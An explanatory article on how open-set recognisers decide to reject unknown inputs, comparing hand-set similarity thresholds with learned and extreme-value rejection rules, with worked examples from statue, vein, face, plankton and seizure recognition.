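# Hand-written thresholds and learned rejection rules in open-set recognition

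## The decision an open-set recogniser makes

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes, for which the system has examples, while rejecting inputs from any other class, which are called unknowns. An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input because it assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data. It therefore gives a stranger's face the name of the enrolled person it most resembles. Systems that recognise faces, identify speakers, sort customers' requests by intent or track individual whales all have this problem, because their examples never cover all the people, voices and animals they encounter in use.

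An open-set recogniser needs a rule for rejecting inputs. A person can write the rule, most often as a minimum similarity score, or the system can learn it from examples of what to accept and what to reject.

The Polish city of Wrocław has several hundred small bronze dwarves on its pavements, many of them made in series that share one style. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, measured how well a program can name the statue in a photograph. The reference collection holds 1,691 photographs of 306 statues, with a median of only four per statue. It leaves out every dwarf with fewer than three usable, freely licensed photographs, so a visitor may well photograph a statue that the collection lacks, and the program should then answer that the statue is not in the collection.

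### From photograph to answer

The program first turns the photograph into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a trained network computes so that similar inputs lie close together. Kargın used DINOv2, a general image model trained without labels, which turns each photograph into 768 numbers. Kargın left the network frozen, meaning that none of its parameters changed to suit the dwarves.

Next comes a comparison with each known class. Usually a single vector stands for the class, its prototype. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, give the common definition: for a class with K labelled examples whose embeddings are z₁ to z_K, the prototype is their average,

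p = (z₁ + … + z_K) / K.

*Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (Pilarek, Musialek and Górska, 2026) describes a system that recognises people by the veins in their fingers, wrists and hands. The system averages the network's vectors for about seven images per class and rescales the result to length one to form a prototype. Adding a person requires no retraining, only running the new images through the network and storing one more vector. Kargın used each dwarf statue's best-matching photograph instead of an average; prototypes did not improve DINOv2's accuracy on the statues.

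The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The input's score s is its highest similarity to any prototype, and the decision compares that score with a threshold τ:

- if s ≥ τ, answer with the class whose prototype gave the score;
- if s < τ, reject the input as unknown.

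*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes this as the field's standard pipeline. A rejection means only that the input matches no known class. Sorting the rejected inputs into new classes is a further task, which ImageCLEF's *Discovery and Re-Identification of Individual Animals* sets for wildlife photographs in 2026.

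Without rejection, DINOv2 ranked the right statue first for 93.1% of the dwarf photographs. That figure applies only when the statue is in the collection. When Kargın removed every photograph of the statue in question, the search still returned a nearest neighbour, as it always does, and only the threshold could prevent the visitor from being given a wrong name.

### Four inputs and one threshold

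An invented example shows what a single threshold can do. A recogniser knows three classes and uses τ = 0.60. Four inputs arrive, with these cosine similarities to the three prototypes:

| Input | What it is | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Decision at τ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | known, class 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.30 | class 1 (correct) |
| Q | unknown | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.35 | class 1 (false acceptance) |
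| R | known, class 2, blurred | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.29 | reject (false rejection) |
| S | unknown, a drawing | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | reject (correct) |

A false acceptance is an unknown input labelled as a known class, and a false rejection is an input from a known class rejected as unknown. Erlygin and colleagues count a third error, misidentification, in which the system accepts an input from a known class but assigns it to the wrong known class. None of the four inputs is misidentified. If accepted, R would be assigned to class 2, its true class.

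Moving τ cannot correct both errors. At 0.75 the recogniser correctly rejects Q but still wrongly rejects R. At 0.50 it accepts R and names it correctly, but it also accepts Q. Rejecting Q requires a threshold above 0.71, while accepting R requires one no higher than 0.55. These requirements conflict because Q scores higher than R, and moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

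Inputs like Q and R occur in real systems. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknowns so close to a known class that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. They found that this failure is widespread among methods that threshold a single score, and that a stronger embedding network can make it worse. Erlygin and colleagues study the opposite error, in which a known input is rejected. Corrupting an image of a known class can move its embedding far from every prototype, and a model of the probabilities then assigns near certainty to the mistaken rejection.

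### Counting the errors

For a given τ, the false acceptance rate is the share of unknowns that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of known inputs that it rejects. Each is one half in the example. Together they describe the system's operating point. The correct classification rate is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly, again one half here. Accepting a known input under the wrong name lowers this rate but doesn't count as a false rejection. This difference can matter. Kargın cautions that the known photographs counted as accepted include some accepted under another statue's name. Pilarek and colleagues plot the correct classification rate against the false acceptance rate as τ varies, which shows the rate of false acceptance that comes with each level of correct classification.

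AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores above a random unknown one. In the example, the known input scores higher in three of the four pairs (the exception is R, which scores below Q), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. Pilarek and colleagues also list it among the criteria they might use to choose τ, but it cannot serve that purpose because it is the same at every τ. As Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) observe in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, the system must eventually decide about each input, and someone still has to set the threshold. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give threshold-free measures.

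The false positive rate at 95% recall is closer to what a user would notice. It is the share of unknown inputs the system accepts when τ is set to accept 95% of known inputs. A system can look good on AUROC and much worse on this measure. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) re-evaluates methods that identify the application behind encrypted network traffic. In its tests, rejection by cosine similarity to prototypes had an AUROC of 0.929 but a false positive rate at 95% recall of 0.359, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the known traffic also accepted more than a third of the unknown traffic. That share varied a good deal between the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.116.

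*Open Horizons* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two scores computed on the same frozen image network, CLIP. The first score had a slightly higher AUROC than the second (87.7% against 87.5%), but a much higher false positive rate when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known inputs (51.8% against 37.6%). The paper also analyses a different operating point, at which the system must reject 95% of unknown inputs.

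Plain accuracy is a poor guide because, as Geng and colleagues point out, a system that rejects nearly everything scores well if most test inputs are unknowns. Something close to this happened in AnimalCLEF 2025, a contest in which programs had to identify individual lynxes, salamanders and sea turtles from photographs, or report that an animal was not in the database. In *Overview of AnimalCLEF 2025*, Adam, Papafitsoros and colleagues (2025) report that the baseline they supplied was correct for 99.2% of new animals and 20.9% of known ones. They ranked entries by the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which gives a program that labels every animal new a score of zero, while an ordinary average would give it 50%.

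Macro F1 also addresses this difficulty. For each known class, precision is the share of inputs given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's own inputs that receive the label. The version Geng and colleagues recommend averages each measure over the known classes and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. An accepted unknown lowers the precision of the class it is assigned to, so Q reduces class 1's precision to one half. Geng and colleagues advise against including the unknowns in the average as one more class, because the system had no representative examples of them and a "true positive" for that class would be meaningless.

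### Novelty and ambiguity

A system can withhold an answer for two reasons, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls novelty and ambiguity. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input is of a familiar kind but the model cannot determine the right answer, either because the classes overlap or because the chosen type of model cannot follow the true boundary between them. More training data would not resolve either cause of ambiguity.

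An open-set recogniser has to reject inputs that belong to none of its known classes. The older literature on classifiers with a reject option mostly assumes, as Geng and colleagues note, that every input belongs to a known class, and uses rejection to avoid mistaking one class for another. But a good measure of ambiguity can assign high confidence to a novel input. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes with a flat boundary and whose confidence increases with distance from it. It labels an unknown object far out on the aeroplane side an aeroplane with very high confidence, so a rule that rejects inputs near the boundary would not reject the object.

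With prototypes, a low top similarity suggests novelty, and two nearly equal top similarities suggest ambiguity. In practice these signals overlap. Kargın thresholded the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest statue similarities, instead of the top similarity. The margin seems to measure ambiguity, but it was better at catching statues missing from the collection. AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.927. With τ set to accept 90% of known photographs, false acceptance fell from 38.3% to 19.6%, and with the newer DINOv3 network from 21.6% to 7.7%. Kargın suggests lookalikes as one likely reason. A dwarf missing from the collection presumably often resembles several of its relatives about equally.

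That gain depends on the data. In the invented example, the margins are 0.41 for P, 0.33 for Q, 0.22 for R and 0.20 for S. The order is unchanged, so Q still ranks above R.

### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues divide a system into a predictor, which names the class, and a rejector, which decides whether to answer. They distinguish three designs by the information that passes between them when the system is in use.

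A separated rejector works independently of the predictor and filters inputs before they reach it. For example, it might enclose the training data in a sphere and reject any input that falls outside. It works with any predictor, including one already in use. Hendrickx and colleagues also consider it transparent, because separating the rejector from the predictor makes it clear why the system did or did not answer. Its rejections are often worse than they could be because it cannot use the predictor's mistakes, and in practice the design is used almost only to reject novel inputs.

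A dependent rejector uses information from the predictor, typically a confidence value c, and rejects when c falls below τ. The dwarf program and the three-class example both have dependent rejectors, because the similarities that determine the class also determine whether to accept it. One can also add this kind of rejector to an existing model, and it can handle ambiguity, but it is only as good as its confidence measure. Hendrickx and colleagues call a single global threshold simple and transparent, but say it relies on the strict assumption that confidence values are equally reliable everywhere. Separate thresholds for different classes or regions relax this assumption but need more data to set.

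In an integrated design, one model both classifies and rejects, with rejection as one of its possible outputs. Some systems train an extra class on artificial outliers. Huang and colleagues use a negative prototype, a vector that a trained network generates to represent everything outside the known classes. Hendrickx and colleagues expect that an integrated design can perform better than either of the other designs, because training shapes both functions for the same task. However, nobody can tell the effects of the two functions apart inside the model, and building one takes close knowledge of the predictor and sometimes a new training algorithm.

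These are tendencies, inferred mostly from the information available to each part, and a well-chosen confidence measure could beat a badly trained integrated model. The design also doesn't determine how the parts are trained. In sequential training, the predictor usually comes first, so its training can't take into account which examples the rejector will remove. In simultaneous training, each part can adapt to the other, but this takes more computation, and changing the rejection rate afterwards may require retraining from scratch. A separated rejector can also be learned. Hendrickx and colleagues cite a system by Asif and Minhas that trains two networks together on one objective, although the rejector runs on its own in use.

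### How much of a rule a person writes

A rejection rule has a form (compare one number with a cut-off), a score (which number) and a cut-off (what value). Someone who looks at a few examples and types in τ = 0.60 has fixed all three by hand. Kargın fixed the form and the score but derived the cut-off from data, as a quantile of the scores that known photographs receive. The cut-off for each photograph was calculated only from other statues, so no photograph influenced its own cut-off. Pilarek and colleagues try a range of cut-offs on a validation set that includes surrogate unknowns, in their case people from the data whom they deliberately left unenrolled. They can then choose, for example, a cut-off that keeps false acceptances under a stated limit.

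In *Individual Wildlife Recognition via Hybrid Global-Local Matching and Segmentation-Aware Filtering*, Pakhomov, Demidov and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in AnimalCLEF 2025. They combined similarity scores from several image-matching methods, using weights found by an optimisation routine. They kept the usual rule of accepting the best match if its score reaches τ, and chose τ for each species to maximise the geometric mean of the two accuracies on validation data. The resulting thresholds were 0.119 for lynxes, 0.054 for salamanders and 0.080 for sea turtles. These values are specific to that system's scale and can't be compared with a cosine of 0.60. A person would be unlikely to guess them, or to guess that lynxes would need more than twice the cut-off of salamanders.

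It still makes sense to call this rule hand-written, because a person chooses its form and the cut-off is set by hand or by a stated procedure. In a learned rule, training on examples of acceptance and rejection sets the boundary. The AnimalCLEF entry is a borderline case, because the routine tuned the weights inside the score to improve accuracy on both known and new animals, which is also the purpose of the rejection rule.

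All of these rules depend on a learned embedding, and an embedding that separates the known classes better can make unknowns harder to reject. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* gives one explanation, which is that pushing the known classes apart during training also spreads them over more of the embedding space, so an unknown is more likely to land near some prototype. The same rule, s ≥ 0.60, can therefore produce different errors when the network changes.

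## A fixed similarity threshold

A fixed threshold looks crude, yet in one idealised case no other rule can beat it. Suppose that every input belongs to a known class and that the system knows the probability of each class given the input. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the most probable class has probability q, answering costs 1 − q on average, so the cheapest policy is:

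- if q > 1 − c, answer with the most probable class;
- if q ≤ 1 − c, reject.

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. With a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.2 for each rejection, answering 100 inputs with q at 0.7 produces about 30 errors and a total penalty of about 30, while rejecting them all gives a penalty of 20. For 100 inputs with q at 0.9, answering gives a penalty of about 10, and rejecting still gives 20. The threshold follows from the penalties, so if the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the threshold should be 0.9.

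The rule only requires knowing whether q exceeds the cut-off, not its exact value. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that when c is 0.2, q must exceed 0.8, but it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps because neural networks often estimate probabilities badly. A threshold on a similarity score can therefore be just as good, even though a score such as a cosine is not a probability. If a higher cosine always goes with a higher q, some cut-off on the cosine accepts exactly the same inputs as the cut-off on q. This relation has to hold across all classes and all kinds of image, and in practice it often doesn't.

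### Adding unknowns

Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended it to unknowns, which much of the literature calls out-of-distribution inputs. Let π be the share of unknowns among the inputs, b the cost of accepting one, and r the expected cost of answering if the input is known (1 − q in the case above). Correctly rejecting an unknown costs nothing. Write f_known(x) and f_unknown(x) for the densities of the two kinds of input, that is, how thickly each clusters around a point x. The expected costs at x are then in proportion to

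- answering: (1 − π) · f_known(x) · r + π · f_unknown(x) · b
- rejecting: (1 − π) · f_known(x) · c

Dividing both by (1 − π) · f_known(x) shows that answering is cheaper when

r + b · π/(1 − π) · f_unknown(x)/f_known(x) < c.

Without unknowns, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Suppose that r = 0.05, c = 0.2 and b = 1. If one input in ten is unknown, the system should answer only where unknowns are less than 1.35 times as dense as known inputs. If half the inputs are unknown, that limit falls to 0.15. The right cut-off therefore depends on how common unknowns are, which the person choosing it seldom knows.

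Costs can also be hard to state in common units. Franc and colleagues therefore analysed a second version, in which the user sets a minimum share of known inputs to accept and a maximum share of unknowns. The best rule still adds a multiple of the density ratio to r and compares the sum with a cut-off. This result supports combining two scores, one for ambiguity and one for novelty. In a test on synthetic data, each rule had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknowns. The two-score rule misclassified 13.3% of the known inputs it accepted. Two single-score rules misclassified 14.3% and 15.7%, and a third could not meet the limits.

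If the only aim is to separate known inputs from unknown ones, the density ratio by itself is the best possible score, because a cut-off on it yields the fewest false acceptances for any given rate of false rejection. Zhang and Wischik (2022) derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But examples of the known classes help to estimate only the ratio's denominator, since they carry no information about where the unknowns lie.

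A rule that ignores the numerator can fail badly. In Zhang and Wischik's simplest case, known inputs follow a bell curve and unknowns follow a much narrower one with the same centre. The unknowns fall where known inputs are densest, so a rule that rejects low-density inputs accepts nearly all of them. Zhang and Wischik also cite a real example, in which a model trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

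### What a distance cut-off assumes

A rule that uses only the density of known inputs is optimal if unknowns are equally dense everywhere. The numerator is then constant, so rejecting inputs with a high ratio is the same as rejecting those with a low f_known. Zhang and Wischik trace this idea to Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, observe that most work in the field implicitly makes this assumption. They warn that such methods can perform arbitrarily badly when the unknowns are far from evenly spread and overlap with the known inputs.

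They address this with a batch of unlabelled inputs, which must include both knowns and unknowns. The density of the batch is a mixture of f_known and f_unknown, so dividing it by f_known ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal ratio.

A similarity threshold depends on the same assumption and a few more. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between an embedding and a prototype equals 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity. A threshold of 0.60 therefore accepts an input exactly when it lies within a distance of 0.89 of some prototype. If the known classes are equally common and form round, well-separated clusters of the same tightness, the density of known inputs falls with distance from the nearest prototype, so a cut-off on distance accepts roughly the same inputs as a cut-off on density. This is the best rule only if the unknowns also spread evenly through the embedding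 space.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) gives much the same justification for a rule that uses no prototypes. The rule estimates density from an input's distance to its neighbours in the training data. The justification assumes that unknowns are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the regions where known inputs are dense.

Real unknowns are rarely so easy to reject. The near-known unknowns that Chen and colleagues studied, like Q in the three-class example, lie close to the known classes.

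### Choosing the number

The simplest option is one threshold for all classes. Pilarek and colleagues tried it on four collections of vein images. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. This rate ranged from 1.6% on one collection of finger images to 31.5% on another, which had only 1,440 images of 360 fingers.

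For images of the backs of hands, the correct hand ranked first for 99.6% of known images, as good as the best finger collection, but the equal error rate was 13.4%, so a system that almost never confuses its enrolled people can still be poor at rejecting strangers. When Pilarek and colleagues averaged the similarities to the three closest prototypes instead of using only the closest, the equal error rate on the best collection rose from 1.8% to 18.8%, presumably because the second and third prototypes belong to other people.

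Some classes form tighter clusters than others, so a single cut-off may be too loose for one class and too strict for another. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025) compared one shared cut-off for all species with a separate cut-off for each. To avoid tuning dozens of numbers, they chose a single percentage and set each species' cut-off to reject that share of its own images. This requires no examples of unknowns once the percentage is fixed, but they chose both the percentage and the shared cut-off based on results on validation data that included unknowns.

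Separate cut-offs made little difference to overall accuracy. Averaged over five models, they raised it from 91.7% to 92.3% on animal plankton and lowered it from 89.7% to 89.1% on plant-like plankton. For individual models, they mostly shifted the operating point, and not in a consistent direction. With a model trained by a method called ArcFace, the share of unknowns rejected fell from 72.4% to 64.4% on the first dataset and rose from 73.7% to 80.1% on the second. On animal plankton, the choice of which species to treat as unknowns mattered far more. Across five such choices, the share of unknowns rejected had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 percentage points. Kareinen and colleagues recommend the single cut-off when example unknowns are available for tuning it.

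A third option sets the cut-off at the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Wang, Liao and Gan (2023), in *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning*, used it to recognise Wi-Fi devices by small irregularities in their radio signals. Their score is the margin between the two nearest prototypes, measured in squared distance. For each known device they computed the margin's mean μ and standard deviation σ over correctly classified validation signals, and set

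τ = μ − κσ,

with κ = 1 as the default. If the margins followed a bell curve, κ = 1 would reject about 16% of a device's own signals and κ = 2 about 2%. With κ = 1 the system recognised 84.4% of the signals from ten known devices and rejected 94.8% of those from eight unknown ones. At a looser threshold, which let it recognise about 90% of known signals, it still rejected 90.3% of unknown ones. These figures are somewhat flattering, since Wang and colleagues report the best of ten runs for each setting.

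A handful of examples gives only a rough estimate of σ and no usable estimate of a low percentile. This is one reason thresholds are hard to set in few-shot tasks. Another is that the best threshold varies from task to task. Extreme value and conformal methods use more careful statistics, but they also calculate a cut-off from scores collected beforehand. The cut-off becomes less reliable as later inputs differ more from the ones that produced those scores.

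### A face threshold on degraded images

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that resemblance fails. A face identification system compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people. In a police search, a false acceptance can lead to a wrongful arrest.

Pangelinan and colleagues used mugshot-quality photographs of 12,926 Black men and built nine galleries. Four galleries contained between one and four photographs of every man, and five contained two photographs each of between 2,500 and 12,500 men. The probes showed 2,123 of the men and came in four versions: the original, a blurred copy, a copy reduced to 18 by 18 pixels, and a copy reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, in which the eyes are about five pixels apart. Combining the nine galleries with the four probe versions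 gave 36 scenarios.

They set a threshold of 0.495, which equalised the two kinds of error for original photographs and a gallery with two pictures of each person. On original photographs, it accepted at least 98.9% of enrolled people and rejected at least 99.7% of the others in all nine galleries. With the blurred and 18-pixel probes, it accepted only 23% to 45% of enrolled people, and with the 14-pixel probes, between 0.6% and 1.7%. It still rejected everyone who was not enrolled, which is expected when a system rejects nearly every probe.

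To find out how much of this was due to the choice of 0.495 as the threshold, Pangelinan and colleagues calculated an oracle threshold for each scenario, again the one that equalises the two kinds of error. A working system could not use it, because calculating it requires the correct answers and advance knowledge of the image quality. The oracle thresholds ranged from 0.296 to 0.519. They averaged 0.488 for original photographs and 0.316 for the 14-pixel ones, and at any one quality they differed by no more than 0.064 between galleries. The threshold therefore shifted mostly because of the probes. Degraded photographs are less similar even to other pictures of the same person, so a threshold set on clear images rejects nearly all of their genuine matches.

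The table gives results for the gallery used to set the threshold. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of enrolled people accepted and the second is the percentage of unenrolled people rejected. The last column shows the rule that Pangelinan and colleagues propose instead of a threshold.

| Probe | Oracle threshold | Fixed at 0.495 | Oracle | Unanimity of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 100 / 93.9 |
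| Blurred | 0.368 | 33.0 / 100 | 91.1 / 91.0 | 86.3 / 97.3 |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 0.373 | 33.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 89.2 | 84.2 / 96.7 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.322 | 0.9 / 100 | 64.4 / 65.1 | 33.0 / 98.4 |

A better threshold would evidently have corrected most of the moderately degraded searches. It could have helped much less with the 14-pixel probes, where even the oracle is wrong about a third of the time because the scores of enrolled people and strangers overlap.

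### Unanimity among ten matchers

The proposed rule accepts a probe only if ten face-matching networks, each searching the gallery separately, all rank the same person first. It ignores the size of the similarity scores. The reasoning is that every network should rank an enrolled person's own photographs first, while for a stranger each network should find a different lookalike. In the gallery with one photograph per person, the ten networks ranked an average of 1.0 different people first for an original probe of someone enrolled, and 4.3 for someone who was not.

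On degraded probes, unanimity's accuracy (the average of the two percentages in the table) stayed within 1.3 points of the oracle's without any information about image quality, but the two made different errors. Across the nine galleries with 14-pixel probes, unanimity rejected 97% to 98% of people who were not enrolled, compared with 62% to 72% for the oracle. But it accepted only 28% to 46% of enrolled people, while the oracle accepted 63% to 72%. When unanimity accepted an enrolled person, it gave the correct name at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the oracle.

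A fixed threshold is clearly better on original photographs. The unanimity rule falsely accepted about 6% to 8% of the people who were not enrolled, while the fixed threshold falsely accepted at most 0.3%. Pangelinan and colleagues attribute this to clear probes on which the ten networks disagree. That explanation seems backwards, since disagreement leads to a correct rejection under their rule. The errors must come from unenrolled people for whom all ten networks pick the same lookalike.

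The comparison also favours unanimity in two respects. First, a threshold that equalises the errors is not the most accurate one. Pangelinan and colleagues report accuracy-maximising thresholds for four of the galleries, and with 14-pixel probes these beat unanimity by 1.3 to 2.2 points. They preferred equal errors because the extra accuracy came from rejecting many more enrolled people. That is a fair reason, but unanimity rejects even more of them. Second, unanimity uses ten networks, whereas each threshold uses the scores of only one. A threshold on the ten networks' average score would have been a closer comparison, but it is not among the three methods they compare.

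Unanimity is also a hand-written rule. People chose its form, the number of networks and the number of different names allowed, so it is in effect a threshold of one on the count of names. Changing these numbers moves the operating point much as changing τ does. In the gallery of 2,500 people with 14-pixel probes, requiring two networks to agree accepted 68.8% of enrolled people and rejected 71.3% of the others, while requiring ten to agree accepted 46.3% and rejected 97.2%. No single limit on the number of names suits every image, because a very poor photograph of an enrolled person can produce as many names as a clear photograph of a stranger. The rule works far better than a similarity threshold of 0.495 when image quality varies, but the variation still affects it.

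How well it would work in practice is uncertain. The tests applied artificial degradations one at a time, while surveillance images combine blur with odd angles, poor light and partly hidden faces. The ten networks had the same design and training set and differed only in their random starting values, so a more varied group might agree more or less often. Gallery size may matter most, because a bigger gallery contains more lookalikes and so gives ten networks more chances to agree on the wrong person. The largest gallery tested contained 51,704 photographs, compared with some 26 million in an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST.

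### After the model changes

In the face study, the images changed while the networks stayed the same. Retraining a network can do similar damage even when the images don't change, because the new network gives the same inputs different scores. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Google engineers on the cost of maintaining such systems, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid once the model updates on new data. This is an instance of a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even an improvement can do harm, because if a component has adapted to the errors in a signal, correcting them without notice disrupts that component. Similarly, a threshold tuned to an old network's scores can stop working when a better network replaces it.

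*The RAG Threshold Pinned to an Absolute Score* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, discusses the problem in systems that fetch documents for a language model and keep those above a fixed similarity. Upgrading the embedding model can shift every score while the cut-off in the configuration file stays the same. The post recommends recalibrating the cut-off after each such change or replacing it with a percentile of recent scores. A percentile moves with the scores, but it lets the best fraction through even when every candidate is bad. An open-set recogniser that used one would keep accepting its usual share of inputs on a day when all of them were unknown.

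Recalibration needs fresh examples. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states that the items used to choose a threshold must be exchangeable with the items it is later applied to, which roughly means that they could have come in any order. If the inputs or the meaning of the labels change, whoever runs the system has to detect the change, retrain the model if necessary and test the threshold again.

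### Unequal errors at one threshold

A threshold can work well on average and still fail a particular group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) gives an example from outside open-set recognition, in models that put the highest-scoring hospital visits on an alert list. Adding laboratory results to a model improved it overall but lowered the ranking of patients without such results. In one test, the list contained the top 20% of visits and was meant to catch patients who would be admitted. The updated model caught 4.9% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 22.6% for a model retrained without the new data. Among all admitted patients, the share caught rose from 37.8% to 40.6%. With separate thresholds for visits with and without laboratory results, the share was 22.4% for patients without results and 40.1% overall.

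That repair was possible because the system could identify each visit's group. Differences between individuals are harder to deal with. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system that classifies epileptic seizures from brain recordings can reject types it has not learned. Four common types served as known classes and four rare ones as unknowns. The standard procedure set τ at the 5th percentile of the scores of known recordings from a separate group of patients, which was meant to reject 5% of known recordings.

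None of the seven scores tested separated known recordings from unknown ones well. The best reached an average AUROC of 0.66. At a threshold that let through 5% of the unknown recordings, it accepted and correctly classified only 18.6% of the known ones.

To examine fairness, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues left one common seizure type out of training at a time and counted how often the system rejected each patient's recordings of that type. They used a threshold that rejected 10% of known recordings. The system rejected almost none of the unfamiliar recordings for most patients, but many for a few. The standard deviation of the rates was between 0.7 and 1.8 times their mean. GHOST, a method designed partly to reduce such differences between classes, did not significantly reduce them between patients. The estimates are noisy, partly because one seizure type had only eight patients, and the system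 may have rejected some recordings because the patient was unfamiliar rather than the seizure. The study did not compare demographic groups. A separate threshold for each patient might help, but setting one would require labelled recordings from that patient, which a clinic does not have at a first visit.

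## Thresholds computed from score statistics

A cut-off at the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation depends on every known score, although only the lowest ones show where a class ends. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. In large samples, the distributions of these values tend towards a few standard shapes, including the Weibull distribution, much as averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve. A person still chooses the procedure, but a program can then fit one of these shapes to the extreme scores of known examples and use it to calculate how unusual a new score is.

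### OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applied this idea to image classifiers. These classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for each known class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities only reflect how the known classes score relative to each other, so an image that belongs to none of them can still get a probability close to one for a known class.

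Their method, OpenMax, changes the last step of the classifier:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments).
3. For a new image, calculate how extreme its distance is from the average of each of its highest-scoring classes, and lower those classes' logits accordingly.
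4. Assign the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class, then convert all the logits into probabilities.

OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is below a cut-off. Bendale and Boult kept the cut-off because an unknown related to a known class, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark, can lie close to that class's average. They proposed choosing the cut-off using some example unknowns.

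The OpenMax test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to make a network confident. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the total) than softmax with its best threshold. Some of that gain came from the fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting.

The Extreme Value Machine, which Rudd and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses examples of other classes to set a class's boundary. For each known example, it measures the distances to the nearest examples of other classes, halves them, and fits a Weibull distribution to the results. This gives a probability of belonging to the class that falls with distance from the example, quickly where other classes are close and slowly where they are far away. Because the method relies on distances to other classes,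 it can set a boundary around a class with very few examples of its own.

In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017), Günther, Cruz and colleagues tested open-set face recognition on 602 people, each enrolled with three photographs. The unknowns were 1,070 people whose faces had appeared in training as people to ignore, and 4,096 strangers. A cosine threshold identified enrolled people well but rejected unknowns poorly. A projection trained partly on the people to ignore rejected them very well, but not the strangers. The Extreme Value Machine was about equally good at rejecting both groups. Unlike the cosine threshold, it had the advantage of using the people to ignore.

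Neither method remains a leading approach. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judge in *COSTARR* that neither did much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Boult, who helped develop both methods, is a co-author of that paper.

### PostMax

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced PostMax, a simpler method for classifiers that are already trained. PostMax uses the highest logit L and the feature vector F, the embedding from which the network computes its logits. The feature magnitude ‖F‖ is the length of F.

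1. For every training image that the network classifies correctly, compute ℓ = L / ‖F‖.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these values. This is the shape that extreme value theory predicts for values above a high limit. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and the program chooses the three numbers that make the observed values most probable.
3. For a new image, compute ℓ and convert it into a probability,

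p = 1 − (1 + ξ(ℓ − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

4. If p ≥ τ, answer with the class that has the highest logit. Otherwise reject the image.

Fitting the distribution requires no unknowns, though Cruz and colleagues do use surrogate unknowns to choose τ.

The probability p rises with ℓ, so within the range that the distribution covers, any threshold on p accepts the same images as some threshold on ℓ. Step 3 therefore makes the score easier to read without changing the order of the images, and any advantage in AUROC must come from the division in step 1. The theorem only loosely supports the use of this distribution, because it concerns values above a high limit, whereas PostMax fits the curve to the values of all correctly classified training images.

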